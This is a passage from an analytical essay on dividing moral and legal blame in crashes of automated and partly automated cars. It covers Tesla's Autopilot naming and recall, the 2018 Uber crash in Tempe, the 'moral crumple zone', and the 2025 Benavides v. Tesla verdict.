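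Brown at least knew he was using Autopilot. After his death, IEEE Spectrum's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Could Have Been Much Worse* asked what would have happened if the car had hit a group of schoolchildren or cyclists, who "never chose to run the risk of testing Autopilot". Consumer Reports later raised the same concern about a trial version of Full Self-Driving, and its head of car testing, Jake Fisher, said customers were "simply paying to be test engineers".

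Commentators disagree about whether customers are testers. Stanford CIS argued in 2021 that they are, because Tesla was developing an automated driving system, released trial versions to selected customers, and told them to supervise carefully. California's rules for automated vehicles let the maker designate anyone as a test driver, so a customer can qualify. The blog post *Tesla's use of the phrase "beta test."* defends the company, arguing that Autopilot was a product on general sale and that Tesla called it a beta to make drivers understand that it would crash if they didn't watch it. If so, "beta" is another warning, with the same weaknesses as the others.

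*Experiments and Consent* (2019) objects to the medical comparison because, outside medicine and universities, organizations constantly run experiments on people without asking them, and few of us mind. This is true, but custom is a poor guide when the experiment could kill someone. A better objection is that learner drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission either. We accept learners because an instructor sits beside them and because society has decided through its laws that the risk is worth taking. This suggests seeking comparable safeguards instead of individual consent, which no company could collect from everyone on a street.

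In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) propose that companies alert people that they are subjects of an experiment, keep existing safeguards in place while testing, and report harmful events well enough for the public to scrutinize a trial and stop it if necessary. They do not ask for randomized trials. Only the first principle depends on consent, and it is the hardest to satisfy, because someone who sees a notice on a passing car has little chance to refuse. The other two would protect people who never saw a notice.

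Early release also has advantages. *Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you're not diligent?* calls it a powerful tool for development and testing, and notes that Google had spent many millions of dollars to have paid staff test its cars over just 1.6 million miles. RAND researchers quoted by Undark estimated that proving a system's safety could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Customers can cover that distance, which is too far for paid staff. In Axios' *Tesla is beta testing its Autopilot software using real customers* (2019), the journalist Zachary Mider says both sides may be right, because the software may be killing a few drivers who would otherwise have lived while saving many more.

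If so, early release may be justified overall, but the benefit doesn't depend on letting drivers stop paying attention. A maker can learn from the miles its customers drive and still use a camera to check that they are watching the road. It might sell fewer cars and collect fewer miles as a result, but the maker shouldn't be the only one to weigh those losses against the danger to other people.

### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

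A product's name is also a form of disclosure, and more people will remember it than read the manual. NHTSA did not examine the name "Autopilot" in its 2017 investigation. By 2024 the agency thought the name might lead drivers to trust the system too much, and noted that other carmakers generally used words such as "assist" or "team". Undark had complained of mixed messages in 2016, because drivers were officially warned to stay alert while Elon Musk's wife posted a video of herself waving her hands as the car drove.

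Since January 2023, California law has barred makers and dealers from naming or marketing a driver assistance feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. They must also give buyers a separate notice of what the feature can and can't do, which is close to what Lin recommends. The law sets a general standard that somebody still had to apply to Tesla, so it did not settle whether the company could use the term "Full Self-Driving", contrary to Bishop's (2022) *Tesla can no longer use the term "FSD" (Full Self-Driving) in California*.

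California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, had its own case against Tesla for deceptive advertising. The DMV's *Accusation In re Tesla Inc. dba Tesla Motors Inc* quotes Tesla's promise that owners could step out at their destination and the car would park itself. Tesla had also advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which no Tesla on sale could do.

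An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found both names misleading. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the judge placed them in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the California DMV announced on 16 December that it had adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect.

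Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and on 17 February the California DMV confirmed that it would suspend neither license (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla still disputes the finding, and that month it asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, saying the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026).

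The DMV had to prove only that the names misled, not that they had caused a crash. Buyers seeking money face a different obstacle. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians sue together over Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the claim. The judges did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues.

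### The 2023 recall

Federal regulators focused on the design. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autosteer. The inquiry led to a recall of 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, nearly every Tesla with Autosteer built until then. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla describes the defect as controls that in some circumstances "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but also states that the driver operates the car and is responsible for its movement. These statements are consistent, since the maker can have a duty to plan for drivers who fail in their own duty to watch.

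Tesla agreed to the recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", so it was not an admission. NHTSA had accepted Tesla's safeguards in 2017, but in 2024 it concluded that drivers had crashed even though they were satisfying the car's checks on their attention. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks with a system that drivers could use very freely. The NTSB had said largely the same about Brown's car.

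As a remedy, Tesla sent the cars a wireless software update. It made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and eventually locked out drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened another into whether the update was good enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and cites concerns from the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. According to a letter NHTSA sent Tesla that May, one optional setting made an accidental turn of the wheel switch off the cruise control along with the steering. Drivers who never enabled that setting could still take over the steering without realizing they had done so.

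By January 2026 Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or nearly 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure whether their drivers watch the road any better.

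## Dividing blame among several parties

When a driver stops watching and the maker has done too little to prevent it, both have failed, and someone has to decide how much blame each deserves. Lin took up this question in March 2018, after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike Brown's Tesla, the car was meant to do all the driving on its mapped route. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own software and paid an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and step in if necessary.

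At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph. Within days, Lin published *Who's at Fault in Uber's Fatal Collision?* in IEEE Spectrum, naming five candidates for blame without ranking them. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), published 20 months later, contains most of the facts he lacked.

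### Lin's five candidates

Lin begins with the victim's share of the blame. Arizona law required Herzberg to yield to traffic, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, 380 feet away. The NTSB also found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly indicates impairment, and it listed her crossing as a contributing factor. Lin, who knew only that she had been jaywalking, replied that a car with the right of way "can't just run over whatever is in front of it". If a toddler ran into the road, the car would still have to try to stop. He adds that even when a crash has become unavoidable, the car may have been going too fast beforehand. His view is consistent with Arizona law, which requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway.

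Herzberg's mistake helped cause the crash, but it didn't remove Uber's duty to her. Bryant Walker Smith wrote in *Uber's Fatal Crash* that the lawfulness of her actions was "only marginally relevant" to how well Uber's test system had performed. Uber also had good reason to expect jaywalkers, since its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Yet the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for jaywalking.

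The second candidate is Uber. Tempe's police chief said the company would likely not be at fault, but Lin points out that her statement covers only traffic law. He thinks a company is also responsible for limits it could have foreseen, and engineers already knew that automated vehicles had trouble recognizing bicycles. He doubts darkness was an excuse, because the car carried lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light. In Uber's defense, a test car will have faults that nobody has found yet, and the company had put a human in the car to catch them.

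The NTSB's timeline supports Lin. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It recognized that she would be in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop within the braking limits Uber had set. The software then held off braking for another second, a delay Uber had added so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. After that, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

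At 44 mph, a car braking within those limits needs roughly 40 meters to stop, and this car was more than 100 meters away when it first detected her. Lin was close in suspecting the bicycle, but he did not anticipate that the sensors would work while the rules for predicting and braking failed. Uber's engineers chose those rules in advance, so Lin's argument about premeditation applies to them.

Lin thinks Volvo, the third candidate, perhaps escapes direct responsibility because Uber had replaced Volvo's software. He suggests that the public might still find Volvo "guilty by association" for lending its reputation to Uber and letting Uber modify its cars. Association is a weak reason for blame, and a stronger one is that Volvo had enabled Uber to set up the car so that the factory-fitted emergency brake switched off whenever Uber's software was controlling it. The two companies considered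 the systems incompatible, since their radars shared frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. They solved both problems after the crash, which suggests they could have done so earlier. Still, Uber decided to test on public roads without fully replacing the emergency braking it had switched off, and the NTSB criticized Uber for that.

The fourth party is the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Her job was to watch the road, but her account was streaming a television show to her phone throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet logged no interaction at that time. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down toward where she had put her phone 34 percent of the time. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator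 would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

Lin had warned that an inattentive operator might become "an easy scapegoat", partly because of prejudices unrelated to driving. He added that Uber might be responsible if it had trained her badly or lulled her into trusting the car. Supervision turned out to be a bigger problem than training, since she had completed a three-week course and knew the system's limits. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, but it rarely checked the cabin videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at hers. In autumn 2017 it had also cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking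 a machine that usually works.

None of this excuses watching a show when the job is to monitor the road. But someone can deserve blame and still be a scapegoat if others use that blame to avoid their own.

Lin's last candidate for blame is society, or no one. He criticizes Arizona for welcoming tests at the apparent expense of safety. The NTSB also agreed with him on this point, listing the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. Lin also mentions federal officials who loosened guidelines, cities built for cars, and the voters who elect bad leaders. These broader candidates explain less about the crash, since a state agency could have required Uber to submit a safety plan but no individual voter could have. Lin doesn't mention that Tempe had a more specific part in the crash. The median had a brick design that looked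 like a path, which the city replaced with rocks afterward.

Lin also allows that accidents may be an inherent risk of driving, in which case nobody is responsible. That is true of some crashes, but not of one that an attentive operator could probably have avoided.

### Could another automated system have stopped?

Lin quotes Stephen Wu, a lawyer at Silicon Valley Law Group, on a harder hypothetical case, in which the pedestrian was entirely at fault and no human driver could have stopped in time. Wu would still ask whether a defect explains why this system "failed to stop and another one would have". If so, he said, we could hold Uber responsible. A maker that promises faster reactions than a human driver's could not defend itself by citing the limits of human reflexes.

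Volvo simulated this crash to see how the car's built-in emergency brake would have responded if Uber's software had not switched it off. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to get out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018, which began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

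Each company simulated its own product, and Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But the margin is large, and Volvo's brake was ordinary equipment on a car anyone could buy. Uber therefore fails Wu's test, even though the case was easier than the one he imagined, since a human could probably have stopped too.

A single better system should not be enough to prove a defect under this test, because every maker except the best would then be selling defective cars. We also have to ask whether the better design was reasonable to expect, given its cost and its false alarms. In Tempe it was reasonable to expect, because the brake was already installed.

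### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings, the Yavapai County Attorney decided there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

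Lin's warning about scapegoats seems to have come true, because the only person to face criminal punishment was the one with the least say over how the car worked. The decision not to charge Uber doesn't clear it morally, since a company can be seriously careless without committing a crime that prosecutors think they can prove.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure in a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Lin's explanation of scapegoating relies on prejudice and bad management, but Elish's would apply even if nobody was prejudiced, because designers leave a human to handle whatever the machine can't, so a human is always close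 by when it fails. Uber's one-second delay in braking is a clear example, since the software was waiting for the operator to act but hadn't alerted her.

Elish's idea only partly fits Vasquez, because she could have braked at any time and chose to watch something else. It better fits an operator who was paying attention and got no usable warning.

Cassandra Burke Robertson, a law professor, argues in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* for dividing liability between driver and maker, because driving a partly automated car is a shared activity and makers have encouraged drivers to trust the automation. She rejects carmakers' claim that a driver who has agreed to supervise is fully responsible for whatever happens. Existing product liability law allows a court to hold the maker liable and reduce the damages for the driver's own fault. Robertson's proposal therefore adds a way of awarding damages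 to Lin's list of who might deserve blame.

When five parties share the blame, they are less likely to escape it by pointing to one another if each has a specific failure to explain than if the charge is vague, as it is with "society". Uber switched off a brake, Vasquez looked away, and Arizona asked for no safety plan, and none of them can defend that conduct by mentioning the others. Shares of any compensation must add up to 100 percent, but moral blame doesn't shrink as more people share it. If two people carelessly leave a gate open, each is as careless as if the other had not been there.

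### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car, traveling at about 62 mph, ran through a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

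According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs said the design was defective because the car let McGee use Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for, had no camera to check that he was watching, and did not brake for hazards outside its lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

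In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone, because he was speeding and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The company added that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified one with all three features they wanted.

By Wu's test, that would be a strong defense to the complaint about braking. It is weaker against the other two complaints, which concern why McGee was looking at the floor. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention. Another question under Florida law is whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the danger, and such a design need not already be on sale as a complete package. But McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and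 the jury seems to have given that possibility considerable weight.

It found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury still assigned him a share. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) gives the jury's figures, from which Tesla's part follows:

| Award | Jury's figure | Tesla owes |
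|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$329 million** | **$242.6 million** |

McGee's share of the compensation is about $86.4 million. Tesla doesn't have to cover it, so for that share the plaintiffs receive only what McGee agreed to pay. The danger in dividing liability is that the injured person bears the loss if one of the parties can't pay. Some states avoid this by still dividing fault but letting the victim collect the full amount from any one defendant, who must then pursue the others for their shares.

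The jury did not divide the punitive damages because they are meant to punish. To award them, jurors needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Punitive damages make up 82 percent of what Tesla owes, so a party with the smaller share of fault can still pay a very large sum.

The outcome also depends on who was hurt. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing, so Tesla would owe that driver no compensation even with the same defect and the same 33 percent share of the fault. Marquette's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury assigned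 Tesla no blame.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the Miami verdict on 20 February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That share is $42.6 million, so the limit would be about $128 million and Tesla would owe about $170 million altogether. If the limit were three times the full $129 million in compensation, it would be $387 million, and the punitive award would fall within it. Tesla also argues that it should owe no punitive damages, because a Florida appeals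 court ruled them out in 2025 in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, whose record Tesla calls materially identical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with its last update in July.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that the verdict would make companies insurers of every injury involving an innovative product and discourage them from adding safety features. But a company that pays a third of the compensation is not insuring everything. Tradeoffs are a more serious concern, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and may be hit from behind. That is a reason for caution about the third alleged defect, but it doesn't apply to a camera that watches the driver.

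Dividing blame fairly also requires evidence, which the maker often holds. After the Tempe crash, Smith urged Uber not to touch its systems unless credible observers were present, because the data would help only if people believed them. In the Miami case, according to Electrek, Tesla told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations.

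### When there is no driver

If the car in Key Largo had been a driverless taxi, nobody would have been pressing the accelerator or looking for a phone. Hanson Bridgett makes this point about driverless trucks, which will have no human driver to take two-thirds of the fault. If the damages were the same, the companies behind the taxi could owe the full $129 million in compensation, and a passenger who only chose the destination would have no share of the blame.

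The victim would still have to show that the taxi was defective or that a company had been negligent, which is easy if the taxi ran a stop sign and harder if someone stepped out in front of it. A court would then have to choose a standard. If it asks what a careful human could have done, a company is not liable for crashes that reasonable software would have prevented. Wu's test makes the company liable for those crashes, and it is fairer here than it would be for a human driver, because the company can improve the software before the next trip.

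Other people can still share the fault, such as a pedestrian who crosses recklessly or another driver who pushes the taxi off course. The company that wrote the software, the one that built the car and the one that runs the fleet may also have to split liability, as with Uber and Volvo. They can settle the split by contract, and an injured pedestrian shouldn't have to wait while they do.

A moral crumple zone may remain even when a car has no driver. A taxi company may employ people to watch its cars from a control room, and one of these employees may be the person most directly involved when something goes wrong. Before blaming that person, we would need to know how many cars they were watching, what information the software had given them, and whether they had time to act.
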